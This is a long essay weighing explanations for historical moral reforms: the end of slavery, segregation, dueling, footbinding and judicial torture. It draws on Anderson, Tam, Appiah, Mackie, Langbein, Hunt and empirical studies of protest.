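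The Jamaican revolt probably brought emancipation sooner, and it made it much harder to claim that slaves were content. But Parliament acted partly out of concern for white clergymen and fear of another rising, and the belief that Black people were unfit for freedom survived. Wilberforce had told the Commons in 1805 that it would be "madness" to free slaves before they were fit for it, and Scanlan finds a defender of slavery quoting Wilberforce's speeches with approval in May 1833. *Jubilee's Experiment*, a history of British emancipation, traces much of the debate over Black freedom to fear of rebellion and disorder. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* notes that most British supporters of emancipation still assumed that someone had to teach freed people the value of hard work. The Emancipation Act forbade strikes, let magistrates punish "indolence," and imposed years of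 compulsory apprenticeship, which were a shorter version of Condorcet's plan.

Anderson argues that by disputing the terms of free labor after emancipation, freed people won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them and partly corrected racist perceptions. Still, when freed people chose to work shorter hours, many whites concluded that they were lazy.

### Black soldiers in the Civil War

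Military service was harder to dismiss, at least for Northerners, because the soldiers were fighting on their side. Tam summarizes Anderson's inference that if Black people could fight wars, they were fit for freedom.

The Confederate general Howell Cobb opposed a plan to arm slaves in January 1865, writing, "If slaves will make good soldiers our whole theory of slavery is wrong." He added that they would not make good soldiers. Black regiments had by then been fighting for more than eighteen months, so the evidence he needed already existed. The Confederacy began to enlist Black soldiers that March because it was running out of white ones, not because it had changed its theory of slavery.

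The Union army needed Black soldiers, but their service also seems to have changed Lincoln's views on Black suffrage. In 1858 he had said he did not favor letting Black men vote. In his last public speech, in April 1865, he said he would prefer to give the vote to those who had served as soldiers and to "the very intelligent." White voters moved more slowly. Connecticut, Wisconsin and Minnesota all rejected Black suffrage in referendums that autumn. Minnesota rejected it again in 1867, but both Minnesota and Iowa approved it in 1868. Michael Weaver's *Let Our Ballots Secure What Our Bullets Have Won* (2022) links higher enlistment in the Union army to greater support for Black suffrage afterward. This suggests that the war changed some minds, though it does not isolate the effect of seeing Black men fight.

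### What studies of civil rights protest found

Historians can study the American civil rights movement using opinion surveys, which don't exist for slave revolts, and by comparing places with and without protest.

The clearest evidence concerns changes in practice. Michael Biggs and Kenneth Andrews, in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (2015), studied 334 Southern cities at the time of the 1960 sit-ins against segregated lunch counters. After controlling for local conditions that made protest more likely, they found that a sit-in greatly raised the chance of desegregation. Sit-ins in nearby cities also raised it. This fits Anderson's account, in which protests disrupted business and televised violence embarrassed Northern companies, which then pressed their Southern department stores to desegregate. That account explains desegregation largely by pressure on businesses, and a store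 owner could yield to that pressure without changing his opinion of Black customers.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines how the wider public responded to Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. After such protests, news coverage, speeches in Congress and public concern turned toward civil rights, especially if police or white mobs had attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, attention turned to crime and disorder.

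Wasow measured the effect of that violence on votes by studying the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. People riot less when it rains, so the weather made some places more violent than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. He estimates that the violence shifted white voters by 1.5 to 7.9 percent toward the Republicans and probably gave Richard Nixon the presidency that November.

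The finding about violence is the less certain of the two. The range of the estimate is wide, and the method works only if rain in April affected votes in November through the riots alone. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024), Jonathan Mellon lists 194 variables that earlier research has linked to the weather and that could therefore undermine studies of this kind. Violence also had a different effect in Los Angeles. In *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes on ballot measures before and after the city's 1992 riot. Support for liberal policies rose, probably because the riot mobilized both Black and white voters. Perhaps riots repel people who watch from a distance and mobilize some of those nearby.

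Votes and headlines are indirect evidence of moral belief. Soumyajit Mazumder's *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (2018) uses more direct evidence, from surveys of more than 150,000 people conducted decades after the protests. White people in counties where civil rights protests had taken place were more likely to support affirmative action and call themselves Democrats, and they expressed less racial resentment. The differences were modest, and activists may have protested where whites were already less hostile. Biggs, Andrews and Christopher Barrie reexamined the question in 2020 and doubted that the protests had made local whites more liberal.

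Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman (2021) used weekly surveys from before and after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 to study how the protests that followed affected opinion. Among liberals and people with little prejudice, the protests quickly lowered opinions of the police and raised awareness of discrimination. The views of conservatives and more prejudiced people changed briefly or not at all. Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons, in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), studied fourteen movements between 2017 and 2022 and found that only the Floyd protests measurably changed attitudes or votes.

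Protest therefore seems better at changing practices and directing attention than at changing opponents' minds. One reason, according to Anderson's *Can We Talk?* (2022), is that people who take a complaint as an attack on their group resist the facts to avoid shame and blame. She recommends raising moral concerns in other ways, but allows that shaming is sometimes justified. This complicates the third step of her theory, since contention may force people to respond without making them more willing to learn.

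### Whether national honor did the work in Britain

Tam denies that Anderson's theory explains the British campaign of 1787 to 1807 against the slave trade. The theory requires the oppressed to take an equal and direct part, but most of the people who founded the movement, signed its petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons. The Sons of Africa, a group of Black abolitionists that included Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, were a small minority, and Cugoano wanted to end slavery itself, which went beyond the campaign's aim.

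Tam also thinks there was little moral error to correct, because most Britons already believed slavery was wrong. In her view, a social norm kept them from objecting. They accepted the trade as part of what made Britain prosperous and glorious, and one person's private misgivings gave nobody else a reason to object. Abolitionists succeeded by arguing, as Britons, about what the country stood for. Both sides claimed to defend British freedom. The trade's supporters meant freedom to buy and sell property, while abolitionists meant freedom from arbitrary power. Granville Sharp, one of the movement's founders, called slavery "a national sin," and campaigners called the planters "colonials," almost as if they were foreigners.

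This was internal critique, though its premises were about national identity as well as justice. Tam shows convincingly that patriotic language was common. It is harder to know whether that language was what persuaded people, since the same campaign also described cruelty and threatened God's punishment, and the petitioners did not record which appeal persuaded them.

Anderson's own evidence that the movement changed minds is not much better. She begins a lecture, summarized in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, with John Newton, a slave-ship captain turned clergyman who, she says, saw nothing wrong with the slave trade until abolitionists challenged it. Tam answers that Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began, in which case his 1788 pamphlet shows only that he had become willing to speak out.

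The best reply to Tam is that enslaved and formerly enslaved people supplied much of the material white campaigners used. James Somerset's case reached court because he had run away from his master. Equiano brought Sharp the news of the killings on the *Zong*, and his memoir went through nine editions in his lifetime. Tam concedes part of this, saying that slave resistance and patriotic reasoning worked "in tandem" and that Lord Mansfield would not have ruled as he did without the resistance. Her account fits the vote of 1807 better than Anderson's does. Emancipation in 1833 is a better case for Anderson, although the revolt in Jamaica seems to have changed Parliament's calculations more than its opinion of the slaves.

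Tam gives another example of a norm that did not depend on the interests of those who followed it. She cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observes that the owners of some segregated restaurants and hotels lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They wanted Black customers' money but feared what other whites would think if they took it. But Congress passed the act after years of protest, so contention may also break a norm that nobody dares to break alone.

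### Few cases, bad causes and people who cannot protest

Critics say Anderson draws a general law from a few cases, most of them about slavery and race in the Atlantic world. Some cases she leaves out count against that law. Christopher Brown points out in his 80,000 Hours interview that slaves attacked slavery in many societies, but no lasting moral campaign against it arose before the British one. The Zanj revolt in ninth-century Iraq, for example, lasted fourteen years and did not end slavery there. Anderson can reply that she considers contention necessary, not sufficient. But the Quakers gave up their slaves after decades of argument among themselves, which counts against its being necessary. Both examples are consistent with a more modest claim, that where many powerful people profit from a practice, argument seldom ends it without pressure from those it harms.

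Anderson's method judges a moral change by how it came about, and was meant to avoid relying on present values. Blunden and Lane (2024) argue in *Vindicating universalism* that the method already assumes the equal moral status of all human beings, since someone who denies that slaves count will see nothing wrong with leaving them out of the discussion. They try to support the assumption separately, by arguing that norms of equal status help large groups of strangers cooperate. Anderson also has a partial reply, which is that a slaveholder who says his slaves are content, or incapable of freedom, has made a factual claim that the slaves' conduct can refute, whatever he thinks of their status.

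People with bad causes use contention too. The white Jamaicans who attacked missionaries in 1832 were pressing a moral claim by disruptive means, as were the white Southerners who closed schools in the 1950s to avoid integrating them. Anderson's test is whether a movement speaks truth to power, but the segregationists also saw themselves as victims of a greater power, the federal government. The test therefore depends much on whether what the movement says is true. In her 2014 interview, Anderson sympathized with the resentment of corporate favoritism in the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, but thought it listened to too few sources to stay in touch with reality. Her best defense is that contention gets a cause heard without settling whether it is right. After Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's buses for more than a year, it was hard to maintain that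 they were content with segregation. School closures gave no comparable evidence that integration was wrong. Contention cannot replace reasoning, because it takes reasoning to tell such cases apart.

Young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities, future generations and animals cannot organize, so the laws that protect them show that reform does not always require resistance by the victims. Parliament limited children's factory hours in 1833, the same year it voted to free the slaves, though adult workers did much of the campaigning and many of them wanted shorter hours for themselves. Anderson could accept such cases by saying that advocates sometimes protest on behalf of others. Her theory would still predict that errors about groups who cannot resist last longer, because the powerful seldom have to answer for those errors.

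## Why dueling and footbinding ended

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah thinks honor ended both dueling in Britain and footbinding in China. Neither practice ended because its victims rebelled. Duelists were mostly gentlemen who had agreed to fight, and the girls whose mothers bound their feet were usually five or six years old.

### Appiah's theory

In a 2010 interview with Big Think, Appiah defines honor as an entitlement to respect under some code. People with a sense of honor want to deserve respect as well as receive it. He distinguishes honor from morality, because a code of honor can demand terrible things, such as the murder of a daughter who has been raped. Maynard reports in *How to stamp out evil* that Appiah thinks honor may or may not serve moral ends.

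Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) observes that earlier objections failed to end dueling and footbinding. The church had long condemned dueling, Enlightenment philosophers called it irrational, and English law treated a killing in a duel as murder. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 and failed. *What Drives Social Progress?* (Garner, 2010) quotes Appiah's conclusion that people were not "bowled over by new moral arguments" when such practices ended. According to Appiah, the requirements of honor changed, so that a gentleman eventually lost respect by fighting a duel rather than by refusing one.

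This theory could easily become circular. People lose respect for duelists at about the time dueling stops, so the loss of respect may be part of the change it is supposed to explain. Appiah has to show that the loss of respect came first and say what caused it.

### From Wellington's duel to the Articles of War

On 21 March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a pistol duel with the Earl of Winchilsea at Battersea Fields in London. Wellington was pushing a bill to let Catholics sit in Parliament, and Winchilsea had publicly accused him of dishonesty and refused to apologize. Wellington fired and missed, perhaps on purpose. Winchilsea fired into the air and then apologized in writing. If Wellington had killed Winchilsea, the House of Lords would have tried Wellington, according to The New York Review of Books.

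Cartoonists mocked Wellington's 1829 duel, and some critics said he should have treated the insult with contempt. Appiah takes the mockery as a sign that the code was failing. But Wellington wrote afterward that the duel had cleared away the slander surrounding him. Apparently a duel could still impress the people whose respect a duke wanted, even if newspaper readers found it absurd.

That changed over the next fifteen years. In July 1843 Lieutenant Alexander Munro fatally shot his brother-in-law, Lieutenant Colonel David Fawcett, in a duel in north London. A coroner's jury called it murder, Munro fled abroad, and the government refused Fawcett's widow a pension. The case drew attention to a contradiction in the army. Its disciplinary code, the Articles of War, forbade officers to send challenges, but a regiment might force out an officer who ignored an insult.

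In 1844 the government rewrote the Articles of War to declare that an officer who apologized, accepted an apology or refused a challenge had behaved honorably. Officers who fought faced dismissal. Wellington was by then commander-in-chief of the army, and Sir Henry Hardinge, the minister who handled the reform in Parliament, had been his second in his duel at Battersea. The last fatal duel between Englishmen in England took place in 1845.

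### Rival explanations of the duel's end

Appiah explains the change in honor largely by class. Merchants, lawyers and doctors had begun to fight duels to show that they were gentlemen, so a duel no longer proved much. In 1838 a former linen draper died in a duel on Wimbledon Common. Appiah writes that the "increasing vulgarity of the duel" finally made people see its wickedness. Goldblatt (2010), in *The Honour Code*, accepts much of this story but concludes that shifts in power were the real cause. The Reform Act of 1832 and the growth of democracy made it harder for the gentry to live above the law. On that view, gentlemen experienced their loss of power as a change in honor, and that loss would have ended dueling anyway.

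The popular press's effect on dueling is hard to separate from the effect of honor, since ridicule in the press hurts only people who care what its readers think. Earlier aristocrats had not worried much about what shopkeepers thought. By the 1830s shopkeepers could read about a duel within days, and many of them could vote.

Army discipline probably mattered more than Appiah's account suggests. Many duelists were officers, and an officer who refused a challenge on his own looked like a coward, but a rule binding all officers let him refuse as a matter of obeying orders. Germany also had a mass press and a rising middle class, and its critics of dueling used the same long-standing arguments. But its army still expected officers to accept challenges, and they kept dueling until the First World War. The new British rule cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the older ban on challenges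 had achieved little. The new rule took hold when many officers already wanted a respectable way to refuse.

Economists have tried to explain dueling without appealing to honor. *The Duel of Honor* (Allen and Reed, 2006) starts from the fact that political jobs once depended on patronage. Patrons wanted men with a lot to lose by cheating them, but could not directly observe how much a man had invested in his connections and good name. Duels tested for this investment. Suppose that a place in society is worth 100 to a man who has spent years building connections and 10 to a pretender, and that the risk of being shot is as bad as losing 30. The first man will fight to keep his place, and the pretender will give it up. This explains, for example, why certain people were not allowed to duel and why duels became less deadly over time, since a test needs only enough danger to deter pretenders.

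The theory explains the end of dueling less well. If duels screened men for patronage, they should have died out when exams replaced patronage. But Britain did not open most of its civil service to competitive exams until 1870, a generation after duels had stopped there, and Prussians kept dueling although Prussia had examined its officials since the eighteenth century.

Allen and Reed's test concerns political trust. The history website Bunk discusses their work alongside that of two other economists, Christopher Kingston and Robert Wright, who connect dueling to credit. Where loans depended on personal reputation, an insult to a man's honesty could stop him from borrowing. Norfolk Towne Assembly, a local history group, says that dueling thrived in such places, including the American South before the Civil War, where planters were often heavily in debt. This may help explain why Southerners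 kept dueling after the British had stopped, but it does less to explain Wellington's duel, since he was not defending his credit.

Moral argument also played a part in ending dueling in Britain. In 1842 peers, members of Parliament and officers formed an association whose members declared dueling sinful and irrational. Their arguments were old, but the people making them now belonged to the class that dueled. The New York Review of Books suggests that changes in class and public opinion gave the traditional arguments new practical force. This seems more plausible than Appiah's claim that ridicule did more than morality to end dueling, because if vulgarity had been the only objection, gentlemen could have looked for a more exclusive way to fight.

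### How a marriage market can trap everyone

Footbinding began at the Chinese court around the tenth or eleventh century and spread to lower classes as families imitated those above them. A mother bent her daughter's four smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly, often for years. In the most extreme form, the arch also broke.

Chinese reformers attacked footbinding with new urgency after Japan defeated China in 1895. In 1898 Kang Youwei, an official, told the emperor, "There is nothing which makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding." He also argued that mothers with bound feet had weak children, which would handicap China against other nations. An edict in 1902 urged people to give up footbinding, and the new republic banned it in 1912. Appiah sees the same pattern here as in Britain, except that the honor at stake was the nation's rather than a gentleman's.

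Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains why families who disliked footbinding continued it. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet, so a family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's chance of a respectable marriage. Mackie compares these families to a standing theater audience whose members would all be more comfortable sitting, but who can't see the stage if they sit down alone.

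In this example, a marriage market has 101 families, so each family faces 100 others. The numbers below show what each choice is worth to a family, counting the girl's health and her marriage. They are invented but follow the general shape of Mackie's diagram.

| Other families that do not bind | Value of binding | Value of not binding | Value of binding after a campaign about its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
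| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 100 | 14 | 20 | 12 |

Leaving a daughter's feet unbound becomes more valuable as more families accept brides with natural feet. Binding also becomes somewhat more valuable, because small feet stand out more when fewer girls have them.

1. At first everyone binds and each family gets 4. A family that stops alone gets 0, so none does, even though all of them would get 20 if nobody bound.
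2. Then 31 families pledge not to bind their daughters and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each now has 30 others like it and gets 6, which is better than the original 4.
3. The other 70 families still do slightly better by binding. They would switch only if more than 40 others had stopped.
4. Reformers then persuade everyone that binding is more harmful than they thought, which lowers its value by 2. The tipping point falls from 40 to 20. The 31 pledged families are already past it, so the rest do better by stopping too, and the practice collapses.

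Members can still be tempted to break the pledge after the group is large enough to benefit from it. In this example, a family that secretly bound its daughter's feet after the second step would get a payoff of 7 instead of 6, and the temptation lasts until the tipping point. Mackie says that any temptation disappears once the group is large enough to benefit, which is not quite right here or in his own diagram. Until the tipping point, the group holds together because breaking a public promise disgraces the family, so Mackie's theory also depends on honor.

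The model also implies that a moral argument may have changed minds even if it failed to end a practice. In the fourth step reformers change people's opinions, but this would have changed nobody's behavior without the pledge. Critics could therefore have persuaded many parents during the nineteenth century without any of them giving up the practice.

Reformers used both methods. Missionaries founded the first pledge society for their converts in 1874, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie later reported that villagers in Senegal who had never heard of his article had devised similar pledges against female genital cutting. But Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues (2015) found that rates of cutting varied gradually across Sudanese communities, whereas Mackie's theory would lead us to expect that almost everyone or almost no one in each community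 would practice it.

### How quickly footbinding disappeared

The most famous figures come from Tinghsien, now Ding County, a rural area south of Beijing. Mackie writes that the share of its population with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919, and The New York Review of Books repeats this. These dates are almost certainly the women's years of birth. According to EncycloSearch, an online encyclopedia, the survey took place in 1929 and found binding almost universal among women over 40, who were born before 1890. In 1919, most older women in the county still had bound feet.

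The correction dates the change later, because mothers usually began binding when a girl was between five and eight. Girls born in 1899 had their feet bound around 1905, while those born in 1919 reached that age in the mid-1920s and were not bound. The practice therefore collapsed in about twenty years, which is still very fast. But the 1911 revolution, several bans, and the arrival of a railway in the county also happened during those years.

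Footbinding declined at different times elsewhere. In Taiwan, the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*. A fall this fast among adults means that many women unbound their feet. Taiwan's Japanese colonial government made unbinding compulsory in 1915. The decline was slower in inland China. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018) analyzes interviews with more than 7,000 mostly rural women born before 1943, 57 percent of whom had ever had bound feet. The share generally fell from 1900 to 1950, with large differences between counties.

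### Handwork and factory cloth

Many of these interviews came from the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who think honor and pledges had little to do with the end of footbinding in the villages. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, they argue that binding kept girls sitting at work, making thread and cloth that brought in money, and that it ended when factory-made cloth reached local markets and became cheaper than what girls made at home. Girls who did handwork for income were more likely to have had bound feet, and binding declined earlier where girls did not do such work.

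One woman's memory that opens Bossen and Gates's book supports both theories. When she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field and told her that no family would want her as a daughter-in-law otherwise. Then her mother made her walk home, sit down and spin.

The evidence against the marriage theory is fairly good for the last generations of women with bound feet. In *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), Bossen, Gates and their colleagues report that 99 percent of the women they interviewed married, though only 66 percent of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Outside Sichuan, binding did not significantly improve a girl's chance of marrying into a wealthier family. Melissa Brown, one of those colleagues, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that mothers probably believed binding would help their daughters marry well, a belief they could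 have acted on even if it was false.

These figures do not show that the belief was false in 1880. If nearly every girl in a county had bound feet, a family could not find out what would happen to a girl with natural feet. Most of the women in the surveys grew up later, when binding was less common and Mackie would expect women with natural feet to marry easily.

The handwork theory also has weaknesses. *Economic correlates of footbinding* estimates that girls who did handwork for sale or wages were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet as other girls, and only 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. The larger estimate was no longer statistically significant when the researchers checked it by resampling their data. Girls with bound feet also did not spin more per day than other girls, which counts against the idea that binding made them more productive, although their mothers may have thought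 it did. Jiao's review of the book *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, published under the same title, adds that the book's analysis leaves out marriage and so cannot show which motive mattered more.

The same researchers have better evidence for doubting that campaigns affected villagers. Women who had heard of a ban as girls were just as likely to have had their feet bound as those who had not. Many families unbound a girl's feet to avoid a fine and bound them again when the inspector left. A society of 300,000 members was tiny in a country of more than 400 million people. Mackie reports that Gates's respondents almost never remembered hearing antifootbinding propaganda, but he replies that villagers could have copied city families who had heard it.

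Other work suggests that no single motive prevailed everywhere. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, find that competition for husbands encouraged footbinding and that a high cost of women's labor discouraged it. In *Footbinding as Fashion* (2020), the anthropologist Shepherd attributes footbinding in Taiwan and two northern provinces to competition for status and fear of ridicule. A review of the book allows that the handwork theory may hold for Sichuan and Yunnan even if it fails for Taiwan. Honor and pledges probably best explain why educated families in the cities gave up footbinding. In inland villages, where most Chinese lived, cheap cloth seems to have mattered more than what reformers said.

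### Whether an appeal to honor is an internal critique

Both practices had some critics who used internal critique in the strict sense. Enlightenment writers told gentlemen, who already admired courage, that refusing a duel took more courage than fighting one. Chinese reformers pointed out that footbinding was unknown in the time of Confucius and that Confucian teaching forbade people to injure the bodies their parents had given them. For a long time these arguments had little visible effect.

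An appeal to honor is also partly internal, because it relies on the audience's existing wish for respect. But the appeals that succeeded added new facts, namely that linen drapers were fighting duels and that foreigners were laughing at China. Gentlemen and officials still wanted respect, but they learned that keeping it now required abandoning the practice. The new facts therefore deserve much of the credit for the reforms.

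Appiah gives morality a larger role than this suggests. He told Big Think that Chinese officials thought footbinding dishonored China because they realized it was wrong. If he is right, the appeal to honor depended on a moral argument that people had already accepted. Kang's memorandum only partly supports him, since it dwells on ridicule and national strength. Kang also urged Chinese men to cut off their long braids, partly because foreigners laughed at them, even though the braids harmed nobody. Reformers also got facts wrong, describing women with bound feet as idle parasites when many had been earning money since childhood.

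The wish for respect can also spread a bad practice. Families first adopted footbinding because their superiors did it, and lawyers took up dueling for much the same reason. Anderson holds that how a change came about can be evidence that it was an improvement. By that standard, a reform that came from embarrassment provides little evidence of improvement.

Appiah also applies his theory to British abolition, where he finds honor in national pride and in the dignity of free workers. The historian of slavery who reviewed his book for The New York Review of Books thinks honor explains abolition only in part. Ridicule helped to discredit dueling and footbinding, but the reviewer can hardly imagine it being used against slavery. He adds that Appiah treats the moral arguments against slavery as old and unchanging, although many people first encountered them in the late eighteenth century. The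 reviewer is not fully convinced about the duel either, but honor explains the end of dueling better than it explains abolition. A duelist risked his own life, and most mothers wanted their daughters to be healthy, so both had something to gain once they could stop without losing respect. A slaveholder's honor depended partly on the degradation of his slaves, and he would have lost both his property and his rank by freeing them.

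## Why European courts stopped using torture

For about five hundred years, courts across continental Europe tortured suspects to make them confess. Between 1740 and the early nineteenth century, most governments there banned it. The case is a good test of whether expanded sympathy drives reform, because two of the strongest rival explanations, economic interest and revolt by the victims, can explain little of the change. Judges did not own the people they tortured or live off their labor, and suspects in separate cells could hardly organize a revolt.

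The historian Lynn Hunt thinks torture ended because Europeans learned to feel for its victims, partly by reading novels. An older view is that arguments against torture ended it, above all those in a short book that Cesare Beccaria, a nobleman from Milan, published in 1764. The legal historian John Langbein thinks courts gave up torture mainly because they had found other ways to punish.

### Half proofs and confessions

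Judicial torture was a way of getting evidence, not a punishment. *Torture and Plea Bargaining* (Langbein, 1978) traces it to an attempt to protect the innocent. Courts had left hard cases to God through ordeals, such as trial by fire or boiling water, until the Church effectively ended the practice in 1215. Italian jurists then wanted human judges to be just as certain, so they allowed courts to convict someone of a serious crime (one punishable by death or maiming) only on the testimony of two unimpeachable eyewitnesses or a voluntary confession. Circumstantial evidence was not enough, however strong it was.

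Suppose that officers caught a man with a bloody dagger and the murdered man's goods, but nobody saw the stabbing. The court could not convict him unless he confessed. Few murderers kill in front of two witnesses, and few repent, so courts began to extract confessions under rules of their own:

1. The judge first needed a "half proof," which meant one eyewitness or enough circumstantial evidence. The dagger and the stolen goods counted as a quarter each, so together they sufficed.
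2. The examiner could not suggest answers. He had to obtain details that only the culprit would know, such as where he hid the money, and then check them.
3. The confession counted only if the accused repeated it a day or so later, free from torture. If he took it back, the judge could torture him again.
4. If he never confessed, the judge was normally obliged to release him.

These safeguards often failed. Examiners asked leading questions, some courts did not check the details, and an innocent man might know enough about the crime to make a false confession convincing. Jurists had complained of these problems since the Middle Ages.

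### When governments banned torture

The Prussian dates below come from Cambridge Blog's *A New Enlightenment Reclassifying the Death Penalty as Torture* (2022), and the French dates come from Hunt's *The 18th-Century Body and the Origins of Human Rights* (2004). German History in Documents and Images gives 1777 for Austria, while other accounts give 1776.

| State | Year | What the government did |
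|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1734 | Banned torture in a new legal code, but let judges use harsh imprisonment to get at the truth |
| Prussia | 1740 | Banned torture except in cases of treason and multiple murder |
| Prussia | 1754 | Banned it completely |
| Austria | 1776 or 1777 | Banned it, less than ten years after issuing a code that regulated it |
| France | 1780 | Banned torture to obtain confessions |
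| Tuscany | 1786 | Banned it in a new criminal code |
| France | 1788 | Provisionally banned torture of condemned prisoners to make them name accomplices |
| Bavaria | 1806 | Banned it |

Frederick II of Prussia first banned torture in 1740, twenty-four years before Beccaria's book and a few months before the earliest of the novels Hunt discusses. In a 1754 order, he called torture "gruesome" and "an uncertain means to discover the truth." He gave both a humane and a practical reason, and it is unclear from the order which one moved him. His 1740 ban had made exceptions for the crimes he most wanted to solve, which suggests that he still thought torture worked then.

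### Beccaria's case against the courts

Much of Beccaria's chapter on torture in *Of Crimes and Punishments* is internal critique. Judges said they tortured people to find the truth, and Beccaria replied that torture measures strength, so "the robust will escape, and the feeble be condemned."

In a hypothetical case, a judge tortures 100 suspects, of whom 80 are guilty, and half of each group can withstand the pain. He convicts the rest, 40 guilty people and 10 innocent ones. Eighty percent of those he convicts are guilty, the same share as among all the suspects, so the torture has not helped him tell the guilty from the innocent. A defender of torture could answer that only a guilty man can lead the court to the hidden money. Beccaria does not consider this safeguard in his chapter, but it often failed in practice, which supports his case.

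He also used the courts' own rules to argue against torture. Courts required the accused to confirm his confession afterward, which he took as an admission that a confession under torture proved nothing, yet they tortured the accused again if he refused. He argued that, to be consistent, courts should also reject torture because they had long since rejected trial by boiling water as superstition, and a man on the rack has no more control over what he says than over whether water burns him.

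Other parts of the chapter rest on premises that a judge might not have accepted. Beccaria wrote that everyone is innocent in the eye of the law until the court has proved his crime, so society has no right to hurt him before then. He also argued that if the suspect is guilty, his confession is unnecessary, and if he is not, the court tortures an innocent man. But the law of proof made the confession necessary. Without it, a judge could not lawfully convict the man holding the dagger, even though he was almost certainly guilty.

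That judge could make his beliefs consistent in several ways. He could give up torture and let such men go, give up the two-eyewitness rule, or keep both and regulate torture more carefully, as Austria did in 1768. The University of Oregon's *Judicial Torture in Eighteenth-Century Europe* describes the new Austrian code, which had appendices showing how to apply torture properly.

Beccaria's book was widely read, with 28 Italian editions and 9 French ones before 1800 by Hunt's count. Voltaire was already campaigning for the family of Jean Calas, a Protestant from Toulouse, when he read it. In 1762 a court there had convicted Calas of murdering his son, tortured him for the names of accomplices, and broken him on the wheel. He never confessed, and in 1765 the royal council acquitted him. Voltaire first treated the case as one of religious bigotry. According to Hunt, Beccaria led him to see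 it as evidence against the criminal justice system.

Voltaire is a fairly good example of someone persuaded by an argument, and in an absolute monarchy a few such people could matter a great deal. Joseph von Sonnenfels, a jurist in Vienna, helped bring about Austria's ban on torture, which needed the ruler's consent but no vote. Reasoning may therefore have indirectly caused abolition even if most Europeans never read about torture.

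However, the arguments against torture were too old to explain when courts stopped using it. Langbein quotes a sixteenth-century jurist who warned that people under torture "confess things that they never did." Swedish naval regulations of 1685 forbade torture as dangerous and uncertain. Langbein calls Beccaria and Voltaire latecomers, and says torture survived for centuries even though anyone who cared to know its defects could have known them.

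### Punishing on weaker evidence

In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), Langbein called the story that Enlightenment writers ended torture a "fairy tale." Pihlajamäki summarizes Langbein's alternative in *The Painful Question* (2007). Courts had an old power to impose an "extraordinary punishment," milder than the usual one, when the evidence was convincing but fell short of full proof. This power became much more useful in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, as states began to sentence criminals to forced labor, transportation and prison. Without full proof, a judge still needed a confession to hang a suspect, but he could now send him to row in the galleys without one.

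If Langbein is right, torture should have become less common long before any government banned it. According to the University of Oregon's page, judges in Munich used torture in about 44 percent of criminal inquests in 1650 and 16 percent in 1690. These figures cover only two years in one city, and the share might also have fallen because the court was hearing different kinds of cases, such as fewer witch trials. But research on Brittany and Auvergne also fits Langbein's account. French courts there seldom tortured anyone in the eighteenth century, and when they did, they seldom got a confession.

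French judges could also "reserve" the evidence before ordering torture, which let them still impose a lesser punishment on a suspect who did not confess. Where they did this, Beccaria was wrong to say that robust suspects escaped punishment, although they did avoid the death penalty.

Langbein argues that judges had long had reason to distrust evidence obtained through torture, and that they stopped relying on it when they had something else to rely on. Hunt describes him as arguing that torture collapsed because judges could no longer trust the evidence it produced, which is closer to the reverse of his argument. Pleasants gives a similar account of slavery, in which old objections take effect once people can see an alternative.

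Langbein's theory better explains why courts could do without torture than why governments banned it when they did. French judges began reserving evidence in the late fifteenth century, almost three hundred years before the ban of 1780. The theory also does little to explain the torture of condemned prisoners. A judge who wanted the names of a robber's accomplices had already convicted the robber, so being able to convict on weaker evidence didn't help him. France kept this form of torture for eight years after it banned the torture of suspects.

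### Hunt's novel readers

In *Inventing Human Rights*, Hunt (2007) asks how equal rights came to seem self-evident to a slaveowner like Jefferson and an aristocrat like Lafayette. She argues that people first had to see others as separate individuals and then learn to feel with them, and she extends this explanation to torture.

Her evidence for the new sense of separateness comes from daily life. After 1750, Parisian operagoers began to listen in silence instead of walking about and talking to friends. In the second half of the century, two-thirds of Parisian houses had rooms set aside as bedrooms. In Britain's American colonies, painters produced four times as many portraits between 1750 and 1776 as in the first half of the century. Hunt infers that people increasingly thought each person's body was their own and that others had no right to violate it.

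Hunt thinks that sympathy grew largely through novels written as letters. "Readers of novels learned to extend their purview of empathy," she writes, in a passage quoted in The American Prospect's *Rights Became Human*. Petzold's *Summer Reading* (2007) lists three of the most popular of these novels, Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and *Clarissa* (1747–48) and Rousseau's *Julie* (1761). They had no separate narrator, so readers seemed to be watching a servant or a persecuted young woman as she wrote. The philosopher Diderot reported that he caught himself calling out warnings to Richardson's characters.

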